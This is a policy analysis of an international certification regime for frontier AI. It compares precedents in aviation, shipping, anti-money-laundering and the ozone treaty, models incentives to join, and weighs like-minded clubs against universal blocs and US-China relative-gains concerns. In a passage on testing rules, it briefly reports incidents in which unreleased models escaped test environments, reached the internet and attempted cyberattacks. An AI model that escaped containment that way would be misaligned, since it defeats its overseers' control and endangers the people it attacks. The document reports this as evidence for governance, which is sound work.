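The European system also rewards good flags. It ranks them on white, grey and black lists according to how often inspectors detain their ships. A low-risk ship can go two to three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship faces one about every six months. To count as low-risk, a ship must fly a white-listed flag whose government has undergone an IMO audit. A government that submits to the audit saves its shipowners time and money, as an AI regime could do for companies from certified states.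 Trager and colleagues add that the IMO has no power to enforce its findings and mainly collects and shares information that ports use.

Liberia and the Marshall Islands have responded by competing partly on their clean records. Annual losses of large ships have also fallen, from more than 200 in the early 1990s to a few dozen, though better navigation and design must explain some of the decline.

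Port inspections affect only ships that need to visit a strict port. Hundreds of old tankers now carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil under obscure or false flags, mainly to buyers who make few checks. A non-member with enough customers outside a regime can ignore it.

AI would be harder to stop at the border than ships are. An inspector can walk through a ship's engine room, but an importing government that tests a foreign model learns little about how the developer trained it or what else the developer is building.

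### Finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has only 39 members, but FATF (2022) counts 206 jurisdictions that have committed to its 40 recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies. Small clubs can evidently set rules for the whole world if their members control something everyone needs, in this case access to the main banking centres.

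Governments evaluate one another against the FATF's recommendations. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on a public "grey list". Those that do not cooperate risk the black list, and the FATF asks its members to apply extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on it. In February 2021, the black list consisted of Iran and North Korea, and the grey list had nineteen entries. Algeria and Namibia left the grey list in June 2026 after completing their action plans, according to FATF (2026).

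When the FATF grey-lists a country, banks face more paperwork and a greater risk of fines for serving customers there. Some banks drop those customers, although grey-listing does not require anyone to stop doing business with the country. In a sense, the FATF has handed enforcement to private companies, which act out of self-interest and do not depend on governments' political will.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimate that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank lending all fell. Their study, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and a statistical method that chose control variables from 2,842 candidates.

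The figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so it sounds larger than it is. A country that produces $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter, would receive about $7.6 billion less foreign capital in each quarter around the listing. This is lost lending and investment, so the country's income falls by much less. The estimate dropped to 4.8% when Kida and Paetzold narrowed the period to one quarter either side of the announcement. Grey-listing episodes made up less than 1% of their observations.

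Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, find a smaller effect, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They try to separate the effect of the formal listing from banks' earlier reaction to a bad evaluation, which probably explains part of the difference. Both they and Kida and Paetzold review earlier studies, some of which found little or no effect. A study of payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments. The evidence suggests that grey-listing hurts listed countries, but how much is uncertain.

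Lagarda and Verastegui also found that listing reduced capital inflows by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies but by only 1.2% in advanced ones, so the penalty is weaker against the kind of country that builds frontier models. Countries that left the list regained only 40–70% of the lost inflows, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A penalty that outlasts the offence gives countries a strong reason to avoid being listed but a weaker reason to reform afterwards. If a listed country would regain only half of what it lost, only that half counts towards P in the participation condition.

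The pressure has changed laws. According to the FATF, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022. Results in practice are much worse. Of 120 countries evaluated, 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well their banks, lawyers and other businesses prevented money laundering, and only 10% supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them well. The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

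After more than three decades, the anti-money-laundering regime still cannot show that it reduces money laundering. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. He also warns, in a passage quoted by Ledger Insights, that "the data are poorly validated" and the findings cannot be definitive. His estimate concerns money recovered, so it would miss crimes that the rules deterred. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show any reduction in money laundering. A certifier of AI rules could likewise be unable to show that it achieves its purpose if it counted laws but never measured accidents or dangerous releases.

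The FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not grey-list the country. The US later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, then exempted American companies from it in March 2025. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list.

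### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The protocol's designers used nearly every inducement discussed in the previous two sections.

The Montreal Protocol had a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It took effect on schedule in January 1989.

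Members then had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. In the early 1990s, the ban was extended to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out would have had fewer and fewer trading partners for a technology that was being phased out. The treaty also let members trade with a non-member that could prove it was following the rules, which made the ban easier to defend as an environmental measure.

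The negotiators had also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible. An AI regime would face the same difficulty with a pump designed with an uncertified AI model, but the ozone regime succeeded without solving it.

The ozone agreement gave poorer countries extra time and money. Developing countries with low consumption of the restricted chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, still refused to join on the original terms. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The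 fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the first time any UN environmental treaty had achieved this. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. The original treaty only required members to halve CFC consumption, but within five years they had agreed that rich countries would end it by 1996. Members can also speed up existing cuts by a vote that binds everyone, including those who voted against. An AI regime would need a similar procedure to keep its computing thresholds up to date, though frontier states might refuse to be bound by votes they lose.

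It is hard to tell how much the trade ban contributed, because the fund and cheaper substitutes arrived at about the same time. No member ever had to maintain the ban against a large outsider, which fits the theory that a strong enough threat need not be carried out. But China and India joined after members had offered them money, so the ban alone had evidently not been enough.

The economics were also unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits. In the participation condition, B was therefore more than sixty times C, even without added penalties or benefits. The United States, the largest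 consumer of CFCs, had no reason to free-ride and could concentrate on bringing in other countries.

### What a wider sample of treaties shows

People looking for precedents tend to choose regimes that attracted members, but a fairer test would include the failures. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. It found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

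Trager and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agreements with "a trade component" are much more likely to work, but this overstates the result. A trade treaty counts as a success if it increases trade, which its members already wanted and which rewards their exporters. Its success does not show that adding a trade ban to a safety treaty would make countries safer. The finding about enforcement is more relevant because it concerns treaties whose members are tempted to break their promises.

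Even that finding needs caution, because countries choose which treaties to join, and governments may accept strong enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, adding the same enforcement to an AI agreement could keep reluctant states from joining. Researchers have also studied only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. An average across so many subjects does not show whether an AI agreement would resemble the Montreal Protocol or one of the many failures, so the comparison has to be based on particular features.

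### How closely AI resembles these cases

The table compares the conditions that helped or hindered the four regimes with those an AI regime would face. The entries are rough judgements.

| Field | Did the leading powers want the rules? | How costly was compliance? | Can others see violations? | What could a state gain by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Mostly, though the Soviet Union joined late | Moderate, and airlines need safe aircraft anyway | Unsafe aircraft, often; weak regulators, only through audits | Very little |
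| Shipping | Yes on safety; divided over carbon charges | Moderate | Easily in port, poorly at sea | Registration fees and cheaper voyages |
| Finance | Yes, especially the G7 | High for banks | Rarely | Deposits and fees from secretive customers |
| Ozone | Yes, with the United States in the lead | Low once substitutes arrived | Usually, but sometimes after years | A temporary market for old technology |
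| Frontier AI | They share some fears but compete for the lead | Low for reporting and testing; high for limits on training | Large data centres, yes; what runs inside them, much less | Possibly a lasting military and economic advantage |

The United States and China already accept the same aviation standards. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum, as Trager and colleagues note, and FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) puts China in Category 1. The two governments can therefore judge each other's regulators without settling their wider rivalry. Neither wants AI to help terrorists make weapons, so they might do the same there. An agreement on who may build the most capable systems would directly affect that rivalry. Agreement can also disappear quickly when a leading power decides that a rule hurts it, as the postponed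 vote on a carbon charge for shipping showed.

**Substitutes.** CFC makers could sell replacement chemicals, and the largest, the American company DuPont, stood to gain from a worldwide ban that forced customers to switch. AI developers have no comparable replacement for a frontier model. Some duties are still light enough to resemble those in the precedents, because a developer that registers its chips or tests a model for dangerous abilities can still sell the model, much as an airline can sell seats after an inspection. If the regime required developers to stop training larger models, they would have to give up the product, and none of the four precedents shows companies or countries accepting that without a substitute.

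If safety research led to training methods that were safer than current ones and about as productive, a government could require them at little cost to its industry. Companies that owned the safer methods might even lobby for the rule.

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. A delay of several years in discovering a violation was tolerable under the ozone regime because the damage built up slowly, but a secret AI project might finish in months.

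Large data centres are about as easy to find as chemical plants because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling, but it is harder to know what their owners use them for. A data centre could be serving chatbots or training a forbidden model, and outsiders cannot tell which by sampling the air. In this respect AI is closer to money laundering, where evaluators can read a country's laws more easily than they can see what its banks allow.

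**Strategic advantage.** States had little strategic power to gain from running unsafe airlines or making more CFCs. L was close to zero for most states in all four regimes, so moderate penalties and benefits could decide whether they joined. The same may be true of AI for the many states with no prospect of leading the field. For the United States and China, L could be the largest term, and the four precedents offer almost no evidence about how states behave in that situation.

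One aviation case suggests that certification gives little leverage over a rival already under heavy sanctions, because that rival has little market access left to lose. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reports that in April 2022 the FAA restricted any expansion of Russian services because Russia's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the war in Ukraine, so Russia lost nothing further from the downgrade. Denying China certification would likewise be a weaker threat if American chip controls became complete.

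Participation also grew because enforcement was often in the enforcer's own interest, which makes free-riding much less of a problem. When the FAA keeps out a badly supervised airline, it protects American passengers, whatever other governments do. A port that detains a leaking tanker protects its own coast, and a bank that drops a risky client protects itself from a fine.

An AI import ban would have this advantage for harms from the imported product itself. If a country bans an unreliable medical system, its own patients are safer. But if an uncertified developer might lose control of a model or help someone build a pathogen, a ban protects the country that imposes it only if it makes the developer's government change its rules. Enforcers in aviation and shipping seldom have to rely on such a change.

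The FAA and the FATF have had most of their success with countries much smaller than the markets those countries risked losing access to. An AI regime would have to influence the largest markets from the start. The nearest aviation precedent is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, an American aircraft that the FAA had certified as safe. After a second crash in March 2019, China grounded it within about a day, and European regulators soon followed. The FAA at first defended the aircraft but grounded it three days after the crash.

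Other governments can therefore overrule an American regulator, even on a product important to American industry. But they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and they let other American aircraft keep flying. A ban on a single AI model after a serious accident also seems plausible. Banning all American AI because the United States had not passed a licensing law would be a much larger step, and governments would have to take it before anything had visibly gone wrong.

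## Small clubs, universal membership and rival blocs

Governments would be more willing to threaten a powerful country's AI industry with a ban if they knew that others would do the same. Whether a certification regime can give them that assurance depends partly on which states join first and what those states have to do while they wait for the rest.

### Minimum participation clauses

In the running example, restraint benefits the states that practise it only if at least four do. If the ten states joined one at a time, and each had to restrain its developers from the day it ratified, the first would be worse off until three more had ratified. Every government would rather ratify fourth than first, so perhaps none would ratify.

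A minimum participation clause removes this risk by suspending all obligations until enough states have ratified. If the clause requires six ratifications, the first five states lose nothing by ratifying early. The sixth ratification brings the treaty into force, and each of the six members then gains 8. Six is also the smallest membership at which the members' bans on outsiders give members a reason to stay and the other four states a reason to join.

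The clause alone does not stop free-riding. Without bans, a state would get 18 by staying out while six others restrained their developers, but only 8 as one of the six, so all ten states might wait for others to join. With bans, a state outside a group of six gets 9 and could get 11 by joining, so it has no reason to stay out.

Founders would have to choose how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. If they chose four, the treaty would take effect and then stop growing, because an outsider would lose less from four members' bans than from joining. If they chose ten, nobody could free-ride, but any one state could stop the treaty. If each state had a one-in-five chance of failing to ratify, perhaps because its government changed, at least six of the ten would ratify 97% of the time, but all ten would do so only 11% of the time.

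### Clauses that name particular states

A clause can also list states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. This would suit AI in one respect, since neither the United States nor China would want to accept limits while the other was free of them. If the clause named both, each could ratify without fear of being bound alone.

It would also give each of them a veto. In the ten-state example, full membership is worth 20 to each state. If one state refuses to join an ordinary treaty, the other nine can go ahead and get 17 each, so they lose 27 in total. If the treaty names that state as a required member, its refusal leaves the other nine with nothing, and they lose 180. That state can therefore demand far more in return for signing.

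Two nuclear treaties illustrate the difference between requiring ratification by willing states and by unwilling ones. To take effect, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other countries. The three named states had sponsored the treaty, and it took effect within two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

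A treaty can also give a state a veto without naming it. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States refused in 2001, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the WTO. An AI treaty that required its members together to hold two-thirds of the world's computing power would likewise depend on the United States, where most of the recent growth has taken place. China's share is too small to give it a veto.

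Founders could limit the veto by staging the duties. Incident reporting and chip registration might begin once any six states had ratified, and limits on training only once both the United States and China had. Requiring only one of the two to ratify would prevent either from blocking the treaty alone. But each might then have to restrain its developers while its rival did not, which gives both a reason not to ratify.

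### Exit cascades

The order in which states leave also matters. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left the regime, other states could leave one after another.

In one example, a single large state replaces five of the ten states and has a market as big as theirs combined. Its ban costs an outsider 7.5, while each small state's ban costs 1.5. While all the states are members, a small state would save 7 by leaving but lose 13.5, so it stays. If the large state leaves and stops restraining its developers, the five small members have to exclude its products, at a cost of 2.5 each. A small member would then save 9.5 by leaving and lose only 6, so one leaves. The remaining four would each be 1 worse off than with no regime, so they would abandon the regime.

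If a small state had left first, the others would have stayed, because leaving would still have shut them out of the large market. A regime's survival can therefore depend on the next election in one state with a large market.

A treaty could suspend the bans whenever membership fell too low. In the example, the last four would then gain 2 each and could carry on. But a large state considering leaving would know that the bans against it would soon lapse, so the rule would make a cascade more likely to start, even though it would make one less severe.

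Climate treaties suggest that strict regimes are more likely than lenient ones to lose participants when a major state stays out or leaves. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, complaining that it did not cover the United States and China, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets. When the United States announced its first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, no other country followed. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and has no trade penalties, so the remaining members would have saved little by leaving.

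### The case for starting with a like-minded club

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. At home, governments would require independent testing of the most powerful models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Abroad, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Amodei wants members to coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation is a longer-term hope. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal starts from a similar group. Anthropic would have to obey the rules Amodei proposes, but the chip restrictions would also weaken its Chinese competitors.

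The simplest argument for a small club is speed. A dozen governments with similar laws can agree on a testing standard sooner than 193 governments can, and AI may advance faster than the larger group can negotiate. Allies also trust one another with secrets, so a regulator that finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon can warn an intelligence partner more safely than it can warn an assembly that includes its rivals.

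The third argument is that the United States and its partners control most of the chip supply chain. A club they formed could offer members access to chips from its first day, while a universal body would have no chips of its own to offer.

Clubs also seem to build stronger institutions, though the evidence is thin. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen international AI bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They score each out of 5, giving a point apiece for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four that admit states on the basis of shared values average 3.5, and the four open to every state average 2. But two of the open four are Chinese initiatives, one only a declaration and the other still a proposal when the paper appeared. The two UN entries score 3 each, close to the clubs'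 average.

### The case for open membership

Ryan's essay, published by the Toda Peace Institute, replies to Amodei. Ryan welcomes the proposal for binding rules at home but thinks a closed coalition is the wrong way to extend them, because the worst harms would cross its borders.

He argues that a closed coalition could not verify much, because inspectors have to see the places where the risks are, and some of those places are in countries the coalition distrusts. It would also lack the legitimacy it needs with governments that had no part in writing the rules. Many of their countries are badly exposed to AI risks because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their power grids and banks have weak cyber defences. By Ryan's account, Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits.

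Excluding states can also encourage them to build rival institutions. Guey and colleagues use a political science term, "competitive regime creation", for dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. They interpret China's new AI organization as an example. None of the eight Western-led bodies in their sample gets the top score for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, while six of the other seven do.

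A rival bloc makes the original club harder to sustain, but only if states have to choose between them. Suppose the rival offers 3 to any state outside the club and asks for no restraint in return. A member that left the club would then gain 10 instead of 7, and the club would need at least eight members to hold together, up from six. If states could belong to both groups, leaving the club would bring no extra reward, and six members would still be enough.

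### How each side answers the other

Supporters of a club can point out that broad negotiations often fail. Ryan himself cites the talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after about a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing verification early. The example also counts against the club, because the United States would lead any coalition of democracies.

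Ryan rightly cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an arrangement built for rivals as well as friends, but the precedent supports his argument less than it seems to. The United States and the Soviet Union did much of the drafting, and the treaty mainly restricted other countries. An AI regime would have to restrict the states with the most power over its text.

The choice between a small club and universal membership depends on which harms matter most. A club can reduce fraud or unreliable medical software among its members whatever China does. But if any careless frontier developer could cause a disaster, a club without China can regulate only some of the dangerous projects. It could use chip controls to slow the others, but that would give China another reason to distrust the club's standards.

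### A global minimum with a stricter club inside it

A regime could combine the two approaches by asking every state to meet a basic standard and letting a smaller group accept further obligations. Ryan's position allows for this, since he calls coordination among democracies a beginning and wants a body broader than any one coalition to hold the power to certify the most dangerous systems.

The cost of restraint in the ten-state example can be split between basic and strict duties. Basic duties, such as reporting incidents and registering chips, cost a state 2 and make every state safer by 1. Strict duties, such as licensing frontier training, cost another 8 and make every state safer by another 2. Four founders ban AI only from states that fail the basic standard. An outsider loses a net 1 by meeting the standard but would lose 6 from the bans, so all ten states comply. Five of them can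 then gain by forming a club that also accepts the strict duties.

| Design | Combined payoff of the ten states |
|---|---|
| One strict standard, four founders, bans on the other six | 44 |
| Basic standard for all ten, strict club of five | 140 |
| One strict standard, six founders, all ten eventually join | 200 |

The hybrid is much better if the founders cannot gather six members, but worse if they can. Its weakness is that a state escapes the bans by meeting the basic standard, so the bans give it no incentive to meet the strict one. The club would need to offer a benefit worth at least 6, such as chips, to bring the other five states up to the strict standard.

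### How states sorted themselves in 2026

No government had to choose between these designs in 2026, but many joined groups that could become parts of one.

| Group | Members | Frontier state inside | Safety duty on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier AI, September | 20 countries and the European Commission at publication | Neither | None, though signatories want mandatory testing |
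| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 at signing, 38 by November | China | None announced |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | 10 governments | United States | None on AI developers; members agree to protect sensitive technology |

The document closest to the IAIO proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

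The signatories mention standards and verification but not the third part of a certification regime, which is a consequence for states that fail. Signing also does not oblige a government to pass any law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 signatory countries a day later and notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement remained open to other leaders.

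The signatories still have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, which produces chipmaking equipment, and the European Commission, which helps govern access to one of the world's largest markets. If they founded a regime, they could put real pressure on chip buyers and AI exporters, but they would risk American retaliation.

**The World AI Cooperation Organization.** China proposed this body in July 2025 and designed it to admit any sovereign state, with no test of political values. The 29 original signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, the Foreign Ministry said that China had ratified the agreement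 and that the organization had 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The ministry said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills and capacity in poorer countries.

Its growth is weak evidence of whether states would join a certification regime. Members have taken on no announced duty to license or test AI, so C in the participation condition is close to zero and even a modest benefit makes joining worthwhile. The organization could add safety duties later, but governments that joined for training and equipment might resist them.

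The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain pact, on 15 November with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reproduces this list from the State Department. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) gives only eight partners, citing a Financial Times report.

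The signatories agreed to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to protect them from theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. None specifically covers testing or licensing frontier models. Unlike a certification regime, the pact concerns who gets the technology rather than how carefully they use it.

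The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a wider American initiative that began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Nearly three dozen countries signed another 2026 statement under the initiative, which leans away from certification by committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

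Pax Silica could nevertheless produce tools that a certifier would need. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and speed up trusted shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money. A similar system could help track AI chips from seller to buyer.

China's state-run press has attacked the pact. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Advocates of open membership would expect this reaction, although China had proposed its own organization before Pax Silica existed.

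### What a middle power gains by joining several

Middle powers are countries with enough wealth or influence to matter but without a leading frontier developer. Several have joined more than one group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the November pact. Kazakhstan signed the call and, according to Xinhua, the Shanghai agreement. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica.

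Pax Silica may bring investment and a place in the chip supply chain, the Shanghai organization offers training and Chinese technology, and the September call offers an early say in any future institution. A second supplier also protects a country against losing the first. If a benefit is worth 10 and a country has a 40% chance of losing it, its expected value is 6. With two independent suppliers that each carry this risk and can each meet the country's needs, the chance of losing both is 16% and the expected value is 8.4.

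Membership can provoke opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A supplier might also object to a customer's membership in another bloc and cut off chips or investment, which would increase the risk that the second membership was meant to reduce.

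For now, governments can easily join several groups because none requires them to shut out another group's members. Conditional market access would impose that requirement. If a regime certified the United States but not China, Kazakhstan would have to ban Chinese AI to keep its own certificate. If the regime certified neither, Kazakhstan would have to turn away both of its main suppliers or stay out of the regime.

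## Why states with frontier AI might accept or refuse certification

Kazakhstan would not have to choose between its suppliers if the United States and China both joined. For that to happen, each government would have to decide that joining served its own interests, and each would care a great deal about what the other did.

### Does certification slow development?

A frontier state could argue for staying out as follows:

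1. Certification slows AI development.
2. Slower development costs the state strategic position.
3. The state cannot confirm that its rival is slowing down too.
4. Audits may expose its secrets.

In the participation condition, these claims mostly make L, the strategic loss, larger. How large it becomes depends on what the standard requires.

A limit on the size of training runs slows developers by design, but testing may not. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and regulators take a month to test each one. Every release comes a month late, but the company can start training the next model while it waits, so it still releases one every six months.

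The company can also use the untested model in its own research. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say researchers increasingly find that their models help them build better ones faster. A rule that applies only at release would not restrict this work, which makes it easier for a frontier state to accept, but it would also miss some of the danger. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, describe recent incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

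Developers can also lose time without certification. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, the company had no published standard to use in planning. Developers might prefer a predictable month of testing to an occasional surprise ban, though their government would lose the freedom to decide case by case.

### Relative gains

Delay matters to a frontier state mainly because its rival might use the time to catch up or pull ahead. International relations scholars call this a concern for relative gains. Joseph Grieco set out the argument in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). No world government protects states from one another, so each must worry that a partner that gains more from a deal today will use the difference against it later. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it better off.

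Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies.

Suppose certification would bring the United States a gain of 5 and China a gain of 8, because China would also get better chips. Suppose also that the United States values the deal at its own gain minus k times the gap of 3 between the two gains. If k is 1, the deal is worth 2 to the United States. If k is 2, it is worth −1, so the United States refuses and gives up a gain of 5. The deal fails once k exceeds about 1.7.

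Negotiators could save the deal by changing its terms. If China accepted fewer chips, so that the United States gained 6 and China gained 7, the United States would refuse only if k were above 6. If both gained 6.5, k would not matter. Grieco expected states to look for balanced agreements like this.

The American and Chinese governments may disagree about what counts as a balanced AI agreement. Slowing both countries equally would preserve the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States would have a reason to refuse an agreement that let China catch up.

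In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal replied to the general argument. He found that relative gains are a serious obstacle mainly when only two states matter, and that adding even a few more greatly weakens the effect. Suppose the United States has a second rival, which stays out of the original deal and gains nothing. The two rivals gain 4 on average, less than the United States' 5, so the deal improves the overall position of the United States.

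Snidal's reply is weaker for AI than for trade because frontier competition is close to his two-state case. In the example, if China carries more than five-eighths of the weight in the comparison, the United States still sees itself as falling behind.

However much a government cares about its lead, it still has reason to cooperate with a rival to prevent a disaster that would hurt both equally. If each country lost 100 in an accident, there would be no gap between their losses, and Grieco's formula would put the loss at 100 whatever the value of k.

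### Checking on the rival

Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. This uncertainty is a strong objection to limits on training, because a state that secretly broke them could gain a lead. It is a weaker objection to incident reporting, because if China hid an accident, the United States would know no less than it does now.

A frontier state can accept certification without being certain that its rival is complying. In Aarne and Petrie's model, inspectors only have to catch violations early enough that a cheating state could not be confident of winning the race. A state outside the regime also has to guess what its rival is doing, with only its own intelligence services to help. Certification would add to the evidence those services gather, though it could do harm if a rival's certificate persuaded the state to watch less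 closely.

Governments could also develop the tools for an agreement before deciding whether to join one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

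Some distrust has little to do with technology. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts its writer telling a counterpart in Beijing that the two Cold War superpowers spent more than ten years working towards coordination on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence about Chinese policy, and arms control hardly caused the Soviet collapse. But anyone in Beijing who shares the counterpart's view will see mutual restraint as a step towards defeat.

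### Secrets and sovereignty

American officials already believe that China is stealing their companies' work, which will make them wary of any international auditor. A memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

Frontier companies also do secret work for governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. An auditor who learned what Anthropic's models could do in cybersecurity might therefore learn something about American intelligence. Limiting the regime to civilian AI would not fully solve this problem,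 because the same model can serve both civilian customers and intelligence agencies.

The IAIO design partly answers the objection because the certifier would not deal directly with companies, and the standard's security requirements might make theft harder. But the regulator would hold files on each model's most dangerous abilities, and the auditors would need to see enough of those files to judge whether the regulator was doing its job.

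Certification also raises a sovereignty problem, because an outside body would judge whether American or Chinese law was good enough. Both countries have accepted milder intrusions. Neither has to accept IAEA safeguards, because both are recognised nuclear powers, but each has voluntarily made some civilian nuclear sites available for inspection. The American agreement lets the government exclude activities with direct national security significance. Both countries also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although US law allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

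A frontier state might join an AI certification regime if it were exempt from some requirements. But its rival would want the same exemption, and each would then learn less from the other's certificate.

### The self-interested case for joining

The argument for membership also rests on several claims about what a frontier state wants:

1. A rival's accident could harm it.
2. It already regulates its own developers, so certification would add little cost.
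3. It wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from others.
4. By joining early, it could shape the rules to suit its companies.
5. Its companies need foreign markets.

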